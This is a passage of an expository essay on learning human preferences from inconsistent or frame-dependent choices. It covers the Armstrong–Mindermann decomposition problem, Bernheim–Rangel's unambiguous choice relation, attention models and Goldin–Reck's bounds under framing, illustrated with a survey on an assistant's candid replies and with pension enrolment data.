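A short program can compute the policy from any compatible pair by applying p to R, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A short program can also build each degenerate pair from the policy. To build R_π, for example, it returns 1 when an action matches the policy and 0 otherwise. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the simplest compatible pairs. Reversing a pair takes two minus signs, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R).

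This part has been proved, but it depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the true pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the operations for building and reversing pairs add at most c to a program's length, but they leave how small c should be to intuition. The NeurIPS reviewer who questioned the novelty also objected that the constant in the submitted version could be large. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a pair 10 bits longer is about a thousand times less probable. Two pairs of "comparable" complexity may therefore have very different probabilities, although observing the person never changes the ratio between them.

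The claim that a sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that a sensible pair must specify how large each bias is in every situation, including why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures, and philosophers have searched for a simple theory of rationality for centuries without success.

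Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that degenerate planner-reward pairs still score well when the measure also includes running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

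### Could the simplest explanation be the right one?

The conjecture could be false even if everything said about the degenerate pairs is true. Human behaviour is complex, so a sensible pair may be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the policy. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, so they would then be slightly longer than the sensible pair, and a search for the shortest program would find the sensible pair first.

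The critic can add that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and a degenerate explanation could leave the initial conditions empty and use a law that simply lists everything that happens.

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong argues that two reward functions can predict the same human behaviour but lead a machine to act very differently depending on which one it maximises. He contrasts this with physics, where theories with identical predictions are interchangeable. An engineer could use general relativity or a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. A reader's comment under the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. One learner might infer that drinking coffee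 is a mistake, and another that avoiding heroin is.

*Preferences and biases, the information argument* addresses the conjecture. Preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, because they also specify how far each action falls short of what the person wants. In the degenerate pairs this shortfall is the same everywhere, so it takes almost no information to describe. A sensible pair has a complicated pattern of shortfalls, so its program will be longer unless some short rule derives the pattern from the policy. Nobody has found such a rule, but that is only weak evidence that none exists.

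The conjecture therefore remains open, but the example of the survey respondent shows why relying on simplicity is risky. The explanation in the table that needs no bias is the one in which the better reply depends on the question order. A learner that favours error-free planners would adopt this explanation, and would explain every other order effect the same way. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn of systems that mistake irrationalities for values and then optimise for them.

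### Normative assumptions and what they rule out

People routinely judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These normative assumptions distinguish between planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy. In *Normative assumptions*, a post about regret, Armstrong treats such assumptions as part of the definition of a person's reward rather than a way of discovering it. A reader objected that this presupposes moral anti-realism, the view that there are no independent facts about value.

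The post considers the assumption that expressions of regret are accurate. In its example, a person receives a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy with the sword but unhappy with the phone. The assumption rules out every pair of preferences and planner (the process that turns preferences into behaviour) in which the person prefers the phone. It still allows a pair in which the person wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and tells the truth by mistake. If the person also tries to get the sword, favouring simpler pairs helps rule out this case, because a planner that works for gifts but fails for speech is more complex than one that works for both.

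If the survey respondent regretted choosing A after the candour question, this assumption would leave only one explanation in the table: B is better, and the candour question biased the answer. But people also express regret out of politeness, and some regret whatever they choose.

*Normative assumptions*, Armstrong's follow-up on answers, emotions and narratives, proposes combining logic with a theory of which differences between situations are irrelevant. People don't consider it irrational to want cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch, because the time of day matters. If we declare question order irrelevant, we rule out the explanation in which the better reply depends on that order. The other four explanations in the table remain possible, including both bias explanations and the one in which neither reply is better. We still would not know whether either of the respondent's answers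 is a mistake, or which one.

Emotions and the stories people tell about themselves may help to decide what is relevant to a choice. Armstrong calls it a bias when a buyer bids more after hearing a random number, but he is less sure when the buyer bids more after a compliment from the seller. If the seller's compliments or insults and the buyer's response are broadcast to the world, he considers changing the bid perfectly rational. By the same reasoning, choosing an option to stay consistent with an earlier answer could reflect a real preference in a public interview and a bias in an anonymous survey.

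Everitt and colleagues get their positive results by assuming that some states are free of corruption. In the survey, the equivalent assumption is that the answer given when the comparison comes first is correct. This rules out the explanations in which A is always better or neither reply is better. Also assuming that order does not affect which reply is better leaves only the explanation in which B is better. Assuming that people generally aim for what they prefer is weaker, since it rules out a respondent who aims for the worse reply but leaves both bias explanations possible.

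Examining how a person reaches a decision could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet at poker, either to win money or to flatter Bob by losing to him. Her algorithm might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if the chance is high, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is low. Reading the algorithm would reveal her aim only if we assume that its variables mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no labelled variables.

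Armstrong also suggests designing a learner to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. This would give it many shared judgements at once, including the near-universal view that anchoring is a bias. It would help with the candour survey only if psychologists agreed on which of the two answers was distorted.

The company could instead ask respondents which answer they stand by and assume they are right. Armstrong points out that this checks human answers against more human answers. The problem is especially direct for order effects. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research from 1983 in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

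## Keeping only the preferences that no answer contradicts

When a respondent's answers conflict and nobody can tell which one is the mistake, an analyst can still keep the comparisons that no answer contradicts. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) build a theory of welfare on this idea in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. They hold that choices deserve respect simply because people made them, and that a utility function is only a convenient way to summarise and predict those choices. They therefore don't look for a reward function behind the choices, and don't have to separate one from a planner. But the analyst still needs a normative assumption about which differences between two situations are irrelevant.

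### Recording the menu and the frame

Finding out where answers agree requires a record of what each person chose, from which options, and how someone put the question. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, call this record an extended choice function. They write c(A, f) for the option a person picks from the menu A under the frame f. Since A is already the name of a reply here, let S stand for the menu. A respondent who picks the blunt reply after the candour question and the warm one otherwise has

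c({A, B}, candour first) = A
c({A, B}, comparison first) = B

An analyst who cannot see the frame knows only C(S), the set of options the person picks from S under at least one frame. Here C({A, B}) contains both replies.

Salant and Rubinstein show that a transitive relation describes C, in the sense that C(S) contains exactly the options in S that no other option in S beats, exactly when C could have come from an extended choice function that meets two conditions. First, each frame brings some consideration to mind, so that under that frame the person chooses as if from a fixed ranking. Second, if the person picks x from S and from T, under possibly different frames, then under some frame they also pick x from S and T combined. The relation puts x above y if the person picks x from the pair under every frame, and it may leave some pairs unranked.

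To get a complete ranking, possibly with ties, Salant and Rubinstein strengthen the condition on combined menus. If the person picks x from menu S and y from menu T, and y was also on S, then they must pick x from the combined menu under some frame.

These conditions can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose a respondent ranks three replies from bluntest to softest after the candour question, and in the reverse order when the comparison comes first. The respondent chooses the middle reply over the softest in one question order and over the bluntest in the other, but never chooses it when all three are offered. No transitive relation can reproduce these choices. The preference within every pair reverses, so the relation would have to leave all three replies unranked, which would imply that the respondent sometimes picks the middle one when all three are offered.

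### Deciding what counts as a frame

Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating every detail that accompanies a choice as a frame. For example, a matchmaker who picks a different man for each woman is not showing a framing effect, because each match is a different outcome.

Bernheim and Rangel, who call frames "ancillary conditions", describe the other extreme, in which the analyst writes every circumstance into the description of the options. "A, picked after the candour question" and "A, picked before it" then become different options, each available in only one situation. No two choices conflict, but the analyst learns nothing from them about any other situation. The explanation in which the better reply depends on the question order has this drawback.

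They suggest drawing the line by imagining that someone else chooses on the person's behalf. A red car is red whoever chooses it, so colour is a feature of the car. When the person chooses, or what number they have just heard, is part of the act of choosing and no longer applies if someone else chooses for them. By this test, question order is a frame in the candour survey, because the assistant will choose a reply for a user who has not filled in a questionnaire.

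Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, object that people produce some frames themselves. For example, people set their own deadlines to stop themselves procrastinating, and their aspirations adapt to what they do. Dalton and Ghosal argue that such frames matter for welfare even if the person takes them as given when choosing. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will disagree about which frames matter for welfare. Their method works whichever frames an analyst counts, and it shows when a disagreement about welfare is really about which frames to count.

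### The unambiguous choice relation

Bernheim and Rangel write x P* y if the respondent never chooses y from any menu that also contains x, under any frame that the analyst counts as relevant. The respondent need not choose x each time, since they may choose a third option. This unambiguous choice relation is stricter than Salant and Rubinstein's, which uses only choices from two-option menus.

Two assumptions guarantee that P* has no cycles:

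1. Every finite menu that someone could make from the options is among the relevant situations, under at least one frame.
2. The respondent chooses something in every relevant situation.

To see why, suppose there were a cycle, with x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃, and so on until xₙ P* x₁. By the first assumption, the menu containing all n options is among the relevant situations, and by the second, the respondent chooses something from it. But the respondent never chooses an option when the one before it in the cycle is available, and on this menu that is true of every option. The respondent therefore can't choose any of them, which contradicts the second assumption.

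The proof doesn't assume that the respondent is consistent, but it does need a choice from the menu of all the options. Reward learning records often compare only two replies at a time, so they may not include that choice.

P* also never contradicts a choice. If the respondent picks y from a menu in any relevant situation, P* ranks no option on that menu above y. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other relation with this property ranks fewer pairs. If a relation ranks x above y and P* does not, the respondent must have chosen y from some menu that included x, and the relation contradicts that choice.

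### Two respondents and three replies

Suppose the company adds a reply C, which praises the business plan and mentions no weaknesses. One respondent answers every possible question about the three replies in both question orders.

| Menu | Choice, candour question first | Choice, comparison first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | A |
| A, C | A | A |
| B, C | B | C |
| A, B, C | A | A |

This respondent never chose B or C when A was available, so A P* B and A P* C. The respondent chose each of B and C at least once when the other was available, so P* does not rank B against C. The company can send A with confidence, but if it cannot send A, these answers give it no reason to prefer either B or C. A reward function that respects P* must give A the highest reward but can put B and C in either order.

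Keeping only the comparisons on which the respondent's rankings agree gives the same result. This respondent chooses as if ranking the options A, B, C after the candour question and A, C, B otherwise. Bernheim and Rangel show that when every menu appears under every frame, and choices under each frame follow their own utility function, P* contains exactly the strict comparisons that all of these functions share.

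Answers can form a cycle even when they do not depend on question order. For example, a respondent might pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, and pick A when all three are available. Bernheim and Rangel use this pattern to show that P* need not be transitive.

| Pair | Choice from the pair | Choice from all three | P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | A above B |
| B and C | B | A | B above C |
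| A and C | C | A | unranked |

The choice from all three stops P* from putting C above A, which would have created a cycle in which every reply had another above it. A is therefore the only reply on the full menu with nothing above it. When the menu is just A and C, P* rules out neither, although this respondent always picks C. Bernheim and Rangel defend ruling out neither option with the example of someone who picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but walks away from a display of thirty. That person may be best off with strawberry or with nothing.

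P* gets more information from these pairwise choices than the Bradley–Terry model, which would score all three replies equally. But no reward function can represent P* exactly here, because any reward function that fits both comparisons also ranks A above C, which the respondent's choice of C over A contradicts.

### Strong order effects and shared mistakes

If a respondent switches between A and B with the question order, as in the earlier example, the two stay unranked, and the company learns only that it has no unambiguous answer. Salant and Rubinstein give an example in which this happens to every pair. A shopper multiplies each product's value by its number of advertisements and buys the product with the highest result. A product worth 1 then beats a product worth 10 if it has eleven advertisements and the other has one. With enough advertising any product can win, so no pair is ranked,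 even though the shopper has definite values.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that as a person's choices approach those of someone who maximises a utility function, P* approaches the ranking that this function gives, so the problem fades as the inconsistencies shrink. There is also some evidence that real choices are often consistent enough. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* tests two approaches that assume no model of the decision process on standard laboratory and field data, and finds that they usually leave little ambiguity about what to select from each menu. How well this finding applies to judgements of an assistant's replies depends on how strongly an earlier question affects those judgements.

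A mistake that a person makes under every frame causes the opposite problem. Suppose the survey page cuts off the end of reply B, which contains its most useful advice. The respondent picks A in both question orders, so P* ranks A above B. Agreement across frames shows only that these frames didn't change the answer. Adding frames can remove comparisons from P* but never add any, so an analyst who tries two question orders will rank at least as many pairs as one who tries ten.

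The method also needs a lot of data from each person. Three replies form four menus with at least two options, so asking about each menu in both question orders takes eight answers. Ten replies form 1,013 such menus and need 2,026 answers. People also can't forget the candour question once they have answered it, so it is hard to observe the same person in both orders. Bernheim and Rangel would allow the use of a reliable model of behaviour to fill in unobserved choices. In the candour survey, each respondent compares the replies once, in one order, so the data can at most put bounds on how many people prefer A in both orders.

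### Leaving out suspect answers

When P* leaves too many pairs of options unranked, Bernheim and Rangel propose counting fewer situations as relevant. Removing a situation never removes a comparison from P* and may add some. If the company discards the candour-first answers, the respondent who switches has chosen only B in the remaining answers, so P* ranks B above A. If it discards the others instead, P* ranks A above B. Whether either ranking is justified depends on the company's reason for discarding answers.

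An analyst might discard one of two conflicting answers because the respondent, when asked, says to keep the other. Bernheim and Rangel treat this verdict as one more choice in one more situation. Adding it to the record cannot make P* rank more pairs and may make it rank fewer. It settles the conflict only if the analyst also discards the rejected answer, and nothing in the choices themselves justifies giving the verdict priority over the earlier answers. Asking the respondent whether to trust the verdict would raise the same problem again, without end.

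Bernheim and Rangel think a better reason to discard a choice is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. In their example, someone chooses x after hearing both options described and y when part of the description is in writing. If it turns out that the room was dark, making the writing hard to read, most people would go by the choice of x. They propose identifying such suspect situations with evidence from psychology and neuroscience, or with a simple test of what the person knew. A choice made in a suspect situation then counts as a mistake if it contradicts choices made in sound ones. For the truncated reply, the company could ask respondents what B advised and discard the answers of those who did not know. If none of a person's own choices are sound, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people instead, which here would mean respondents who saw the whole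 reply.

This is stricter than discarding whichever answers prevent a consistent ranking, because each deletion needs evidence about how the person processed information. Bernheim and Rangel also consider keeping only the situations in which choices are coherent, but any choice is coherent on its own, and they have no general rule for how narrow a set is too narrow. Keeping only simple choices between two options is appealing if people handle them better, but it would delete the menu that broke the cycle. If the analyst instead goes with whatever the person usually chooses, they can change which choice that is by adding any number of variations of one frame. An unusual frame may also be the one that presents the information most clearly.

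### The case for modelling how people choose

Other economists think an analyst should explain the inconsistency before drawing conclusions about welfare. Manzini and Mariotti (2014) argue for this model-based approach over a "model-less" one in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*. In *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, Rubinstein and Salant (2012) assume that a person's different rankings come from a cognitive process that distorts one underlying set of preferences. An analyst with a model of that process can try to infer those preferences. Rubinstein and Salant do this for small errors of assessment and for satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough.

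P* can miss preferences when people satisfice. Any good-enough option wins if it comes first on the list, so P* ranks none of the good-enough options against one another. Yet someone who controls the list and knows how the person chooses would put the best options first. Salant and Rubinstein had already pointed out a similar problem with people who consider only the first few options that catch their eye. For such people, agreement across frames ranks x above y only if x is both better and more noticeable, so swapping the order of preference with the order of attention would leave the result unchanged.

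In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) argue that P* is a sensible guide to welfare only if people consider everything on the menu. A person using a search engine may choose the best result on the first page and never see a better one on the second. In their model, a person has one fixed ranking and picks the best option among those they notice. The model's only assumption about attention is that removing an unnoticed option does not change which other options the person notices.

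This model can explain the respondent whose answers form a cycle. Suppose the respondent likes C best, then A, then B, but mistakes C for a copy of B whenever both are on the screen, and so overlooks C.

| Menu | Replies the respondent notices | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | A |
| B, C | B | B |
| A, C | A, C | C |
| A, B, C | A, B | A |

The choices are the same as before, so P* still ranks B above C, even though the respondent prefers C. If there were evidence that the respondent overlooked C in two of the answers, Bernheim and Rangel's refinement would drop those answers. That would remove the basis for ranking B above C. It would also remove the menu of all three replies, without which the guarantee against cycles no longer holds.

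In this example the attention model allows C to rank above B but does not require it, since a respondent with the ranking A, B, C could have given the same answers by overlooking A on one menu. Masatlioglu and colleagues report a sharper conflict, in which their model implies one ranking and P* gives the opposite one. It can arise with four replies. Suppose a respondent picks A from {A, B, D} but D from {A, D}. Removing B changed the choice, so the respondent must have noticed B and preferred A to it. Suppose the same person picks B from {B, C, D} but D from {B, D}. By the same reasoning they prefer B to C, and therefore A to C. But they may overlook A whenever C is on the menu, in which case they never choose A from those menus, and P* puts C above A.

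The attention model draws these further conclusions by assuming what people notice, much as inverse reinforcement learning assumes a planner. If that assumption is wrong, the ranking is wrong too. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, argues that attempts to recover hidden objectives from partly incoherent choices face serious conceptual difficulties. But an analyst who uses P* without asking what people noticed is in effect assuming that they noticed everything.

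### When many versions of a model fit

Even after an analyst settles on a model, it may fit the same choices in many ways. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) presents software that lists all of these ways. Its running example is the same cyclic pattern. The attention model of Masatlioglu and colleagues explains the pattern in 11 ways, each pairing a ranking with a list of what the person notices on each menu. A rival model, in which people may overlook options on a long menu but still notice them on a shorter one, explains it in 6. A third, in which people first eliminate some options by one criterion and then choose by another, explains it in 12.

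To shorten these lists, Akgün and Gerasimou discard a version if another is closer to ordinary rational choice and otherwise alike. For the attention models, this means discarding a version if, in another with the same ranking, the person notices at least as much on every menu and more on at least one. This leaves three of the 11 versions and three of the 6.

| Model | Rankings that survive |
|---|---|
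| Removing an unnoticed option changes nothing | A, B, C; A, C, B; C, A, B |
| People notice on a short menu what they notice on a longer one | B, C, A; C, B, A; C, A, B |

The rule compares only versions with the same ranking, so it cannot choose between rankings. Every version of the first model puts A above B, and every version of the second puts C above A. The only ranking both models allow is C, A, B, which puts C above B, the reverse of their order under P*. This ranking could still be wrong, because the respondent may not fit either model.

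Akgün and Gerasimou also analysed two online experiments in which members of a knitting website chose among four dresses or five ponchos. A single strict ranking explained every choice of 195 out of 277 people in the dress experiment and 169 out of 336 in the poncho experiment. The model of Masatlioglu and colleagues explained every choice of 91.5% of the 82 people whose dress choices fitted no single ranking. It did so in an average of 1,932 ways per person, of which about eight remained.

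This good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same model also fit about 37% of simulated people who picked dresses at random and every simulated person who picked ponchos at random. None of its fits to real people passed a test designed to exclude fits that random choice could easily produce. Akgün and Gerasimou then tried fitting each person's choices with a single ranking, allowing a few exceptions. This usually left one possible ranking per person, and 68% of the fits for dresses and 80% for ponchos passed the test. But this method typically treats one or two of a person's choices as mistakes, so its ranking contradicts choices that P* would not.

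## Bounding preferences when each person answers in only one order

Because nobody in the candour survey answers in both orders, the company cannot work out P*, the ranking that no answer contradicts, for any respondent. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, use two groups of people who each answer once to learn about the share of a population that prefers a given option. Their 2018 working paper, *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, opens with a made-up internet company that asks customers for permission to use their data. In the example, 40% give permission when they have to opt in and 65% when they have to opt out. The candour survey happens to have the same percentages, so the calculations carry over unchanged.

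### Two potential answers per person

Goldin and Reck borrow their notation from research on treatment effects, where each patient has one outcome with the treatment and one without, and the researcher sees only one of them. In the candour survey, let Dᵢ be 1 if respondent i gets the candour question first and 0 if the comparison comes first. The respondent would answer Yᵢ(1) in the first order and Yᵢ(0) in the second. Each answer is 1 for the blunt reply A or 0 for the warmer reply B. The company sees Dᵢ and one of the two answers, but never Yᵢ*, the reply the respondent actually prefers.

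A consistent respondent is one who would give the same answer in both orders. In symbols, consistency is

Cᵢ = 1 − |Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)|

which equals 1 for consistent respondents and 0 for everyone else. The company cannot observe Cᵢ for any individual either.

### Four assumptions

Frame separability is the normative assumption that question order is a frame, meaning that Yᵢ* does not depend on D. Goldin and Reck would still count an order as a frame if it made one answer more tiring to give, provided the effort didn't change which answer the person preferred.

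Frame exogeneity means D is unrelated to the pair of answers a person would give. The company's coin toss guarantees this. If the company had opened with the candour question on weekdays and with the comparison at weekends, the two groups might have contained different kinds of people.

The consistency principle is the assumption that anyone who would choose the same reply in both orders prefers that reply. It implies nothing about anyone else's preferences. Goldin and Reck present it as the smallest possible relaxation of the usual assumption in economics that people prefer whatever they choose. The principle fails when people make the same mistake in both orders, as they might with the truncated reply B.

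Frame monotonicity requires Yᵢ(1) ≥ Yᵢ(0) for every respondent, so the candour question may move people from B to A but must not move anyone from A to B. This is easy to believe for the opt-in and opt-out policies, because few people would share their data only when sharing is not the default. It is less obvious for question order, because someone who has just said that candour matters might read the blunt reply more critically and decide that it is merely rude.

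### The survey with monotonicity

Monotonicity makes it possible to count the consistent respondents without identifying them. People who choose A when the comparison comes first would also choose it straight after the candour question, because that question can only push them towards A. They make up 40% of their group and, because a coin toss formed the groups, 40% of everyone. By the same reasoning, the 35% who choose B straight after the candour question would choose it in either order. The remaining 25% would choose B if the comparison came first and A if it came straight after the candour question.

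| | Would choose A if the comparison came first | Would choose B if the comparison came first |
|---|---|---|
| Would choose A if the candour question came first | 40% | 25% |
| Would choose B if the candour question came first | 0% | 35% |

Consistent respondents are therefore 75% of the population, and the share of them who prefer A is 40/75, or 53.3%. Writing Y(0) and Y(1) for the shares choosing A in the two groups, the general formula is

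share of consistent respondents who prefer A = Y(0) / [Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)]

This is a point estimate that needs no assumption about why the order affects anyone. Its sampling error grows as the consistent group shrinks. With 1,000 respondents in each order, the standard-error formula in Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) gives a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points, just small enough to exclude an even split.

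For the population as a whole there is only an interval. If a fraction s of the order-followers prefer A, the share of all respondents who prefer A is

0.40 + 0.25s

and since s can be anything from 0 to 1, this lies between 40% and 65%. A has a majority only if more than 40% of the order-followers prefer it. The earlier models of the order effect each pick a point in this interval. Trusting only the comparison-first answers gives 40%, trusting only the candour-first answers gives 65%, and assuming equal and opposite pushes gives about 53%.

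Averaging the two groups gives 52.5%, which amounts to assuming that exactly half of the order-followers prefer A. Goldin and Reck point out that such averages are biased towards 50% relative to the views of consistent voters, which can matter in a referendum that needs more than a simple majority. Suppose 42% of voters would support a proposal under either of two wordings, 18% would oppose it under either, and 40% would vote whichever way the wording favours. If half the voters see each wording, 62% will support the proposal, which is less than two-thirds, even though 70% of the consistent voters support it.

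The consistent respondents may be all that matters for some purposes. Someone who thinks that people who switch have no real preference between the two replies can use 53.3% as the final figure. But the company has to send a reply to the switchers too.

### When the order pushes people in both directions

Some people might choose A only when the comparison comes first. Goldin and Reck call them frame-defiers. The monotonicity assumption rules them out, but random error alone would produce some. Suppose every respondent chooses A with probability 0.65 after the candour question and 0.40 otherwise, with each answer drawn independently, roughly as in the Boltzmann model. Then 0.40 × 0.35, or 14% of people, would be frame-defiers by chance. Some people would also give the same answer in both orders by chance, which would undermine the consistency principle.

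Dropping monotonicity while keeping the other three assumptions leaves much wider bounds. Let α be the share of frame-defiers. The 40% who choose A in the comparison-first group now include them, so only 0.40 − α always choose A. The 35% who choose B after the candour question include them too, which leaves 0.35 − α who always choose B. Everyone else follows the order, and that group grows to 0.25 + α. The share of consistent respondents who prefer A becomes

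(0.40 − α) / (0.75 − 2α)

| Frame-defiers | Always A | Always B | Follow the order | Consistent respondents who prefer A | Everyone who prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 35% | 25% | 53.3% | 40% to 65% |
| 10% | 30% | 25% | 35% | 54.5% | 30% to 75% |
| 20% | 20% | 15% | 45% | 57.1% | 20% to 85% |
| 35% | 5% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 5% to 100% |

α can't exceed 0.35, because the number of people who always choose B cannot be negative. Consistent respondents' support for A is therefore somewhere from 53.3% to 100%. It never drops below 53.3% because each additional defier removes equal numbers from both consistent groups, and the larger group keeps a growing share of what is left. A's majority among consistent respondents thus survives the loss of monotonicity, although at the extreme it is a majority of only 5% of the population.

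The lower bound for the whole population assumes that no inconsistent respondent prefers A. Only the people who always choose A then prefer it, and their share is 0.40 − α, which could be as low as 5%. The upper bound assumes that every inconsistent respondent prefers A, so the share is 0.65 + α, which could be as high as 100%. From two large random samples, the company would learn only that at least 5% of people prefer the blunt reply.

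Without monotonicity, most people can prefer an option that most people reject in both orders. Consider a different population, in which 10% always choose A, 25% always choose B, 35% choose A only after the candour question, and 30% choose A only when the comparison comes first. A gets 45% of the answers when the candour question comes first and 40% when the comparison does, so it loses in both orders. But suppose everyone who switches prefers A, because the candour question reminds the 35% of what they value and puts the 30% off the blunt reply by making them think about bluntness. Then 75% of the population prefers A, but a different part of that majority chooses B in each order.

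This cannot happen under monotonicity. All the switchers would then choose A in the same order, so if a majority preferred A, a majority would choose it in that order. The share who prefer A would have to lie between 40% and 45%.

### From an interval to a point

Under all four assumptions, Goldin and Reck show that the share of everyone who prefers A equals

(share of consistent respondents who prefer A) − cov(Y*, C) / (share who are consistent)

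where cov(Y*, C) is the covariance between preferring A and being consistent. If people who prefer A are neither more nor less consistent than people who prefer B, the covariance is zero and the population share is 53.3%, the same as among consistent respondents. Knowing only the sign of the covariance already helps. If consistent people are at least as likely to prefer A as the others are, the interval shrinks to between 40% and 53.3%, and in the opposite case it is 53.3% to 65%.

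The covariance is probably not zero. Susceptibility to a frame may be a lasting trait that depends on education or experience, which may also affect what people want. Or people may think hard only when a choice matters to them. In that case, if people who want candour care much more about the choice than people who want warmth, the order will mostly sway those who want warmth.

One remedy is for the company to group people by similar observed traits. It estimates the preferences of the consistent respondents in each group, applies that estimate to the group's inconsistent members, and then averages over the population. Suppose half the respondents are experienced users of the assistant and half are new.

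| | Choose A, comparison first | Choose A, candour first | Consistent | Consistent respondents who prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced users | 65% | 70% | 95% | 68.4% |
| New users | 15% | 60% | 55% | 27.3% |
| Everyone | 40% | 65% | 75% | 53.3% |

Averaging the two kinds of users gives 47.8%, so B is now preferred. The overall figure of 53.3% was higher because experienced users, who tend to like blunt replies, are over-represented among consistent users.

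This calculation requires that, within each group, consistent and inconsistent people have the same distribution of preferences. Experience with the assistant would have to account for the whole connection between liking candour and resisting the effect of question order. If new users who care strongly about candour also resist that effect more than other new users, the estimate is still wrong. Monotonicity must also hold within each group, and the company has to record traits that question order cannot influence, which rules out asking people how direct they are straight after the candour question.

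### Changing how easily people are swayed

Goldin and Reck propose decision-quality instruments as the other remedy, which doesn't depend on having measured the right traits. These instruments are features of the situation that change how susceptible people are to a frame without changing what they prefer. Time pressure is one candidate. Another is asking some people to memorise a ten-digit number before they choose, which leaves them less attention for the choice.

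Suppose the company uses a second coin toss to decide which respondents to hurry and which to let take their time, with half in each group. Hurried respondents choose A 65% of the time after the candour question and 40% otherwise, as before. Unhurried respondents choose A 50% of the time after the candour question and 45% otherwise. These numbers come from Goldin and Reck's illustration.

| | Always choose A | Always choose B | Follow the order | Consistent respondents who prefer A |
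|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 40% | 35% | 25% | 53.3% |
| Unhurried | 45% | 50% | 5% | 47.4% |

Extra time makes another 20% of the population consistent. A quarter of these people (5% of the population) prefer A and the rest (15%) prefer B, which is evidence about people whose preferences were missing. The unhurried answers also narrow the population interval to between 45% and 50%.

A single estimate requires one more assumption, about the 5% who follow the order even when they have time. The *Online Appendix* describes ways to extrapolate from the observed pattern. With only two points, the simplest is a straight line. The share preferring A falls from 53.3% when 75% are consistent to 47.4% when 95% are, and continuing the line to 100% gives about 45.9%. Data from more levels of time pressure would show whether a straight line is reasonable and make it possible to fit a curve.

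This works only if the company assigns both the order and the time pressure at random. Extra time must make some people more consistent and no one less consistent, and it must not change anyone's preferences. The consistency principle and monotonicity must also hold both with and without time pressure. Hurried respondents could easily violate the consistency principle, because they may skim a long reply and misjudge it in both orders.

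The method also needs large samples because it relies on a difference between differences. With 1,000 people in each of the four combinations, Goldin and Reck's formula gives a margin of error of about 17 percentage points around the estimate of 25%. If the instrument affects few people, the estimate can be badly biased as well as imprecise.

### Pension enrolment at one firm

Goldin and Reck applied their method to employees of a large American health care and insurance firm, using data that Madrian and Shea had studied in 2001. Before April 1998, new employees had to sign up for the firm's pension plan. From then on, the firm enrolled them automatically at 3% of salary unless they opted out. The data cover 4,185 people hired in the year before the change and 5,702 hired in the year after. Enrolment was 49.1% in the earlier group and 85.9% in the later one.

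Under the four assumptions, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol, with a standard error of 0.6 points. Conclusions about all employees depend on further assumptions.

| Assumptions, beyond separability, exogeneity and the consistency principle | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% to 100% |
| Monotonicity | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| Monotonicity, and consistent employees are at least as likely to prefer enrolling | 49.1% to 77.7% |
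| Monotonicity, and consistency is unrelated to preference | 77.7% |
| Monotonicity, and consistency is unrelated to preference among employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | about 75% |
| Employees go against the default only when enough is at stake for them | 69.2% |

The range runs from 35.0% to 100%, even though nearly half the employees signed up without automatic enrolment, because some of them could, in principle, have been defiers who enrolled only because the firm had not already enrolled them. Monotonicity rules out defiers, and participation was higher under automatic enrolment in every demographic group, which is consistent with that assumption.

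Goldin and Reck doubt that consistency and preference were unrelated. Groups with more consistent employees also had more who preferred to enrol, and pay was a large part of the reason. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling. Comparing employees with similar traits gives an estimate that about 71% of inconsistent employees prefer to enrol, while the model in which stakes drive consistency gives only 56%. The estimates differ by 15 points for the people whose choices the firm's policy changes, although both imply that a majority of them prefer to enrol.

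Goldin and Reck estimate that most of the youngest and lowest-paid employees preferred to stay out of the plan. These employees may share a bias, undervaluing their future under either policy, in which case the consistency principle fails for them. But they also had a sensible reason to stay out, because the firm's matching contributions belonged to an employee only after two years in the job, and the groups least inclined to enrol were also the most likely to leave before then.

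These employees were not randomly assigned to a policy. Goldin and Reck consider the two groups similar, though employees under 30 made up 31% of the earlier group and 37% of the later one. Comparing employees with similar traits accounts for such differences, as long as hiring date is otherwise unrelated to how people would choose.

### A check against a neutral frame

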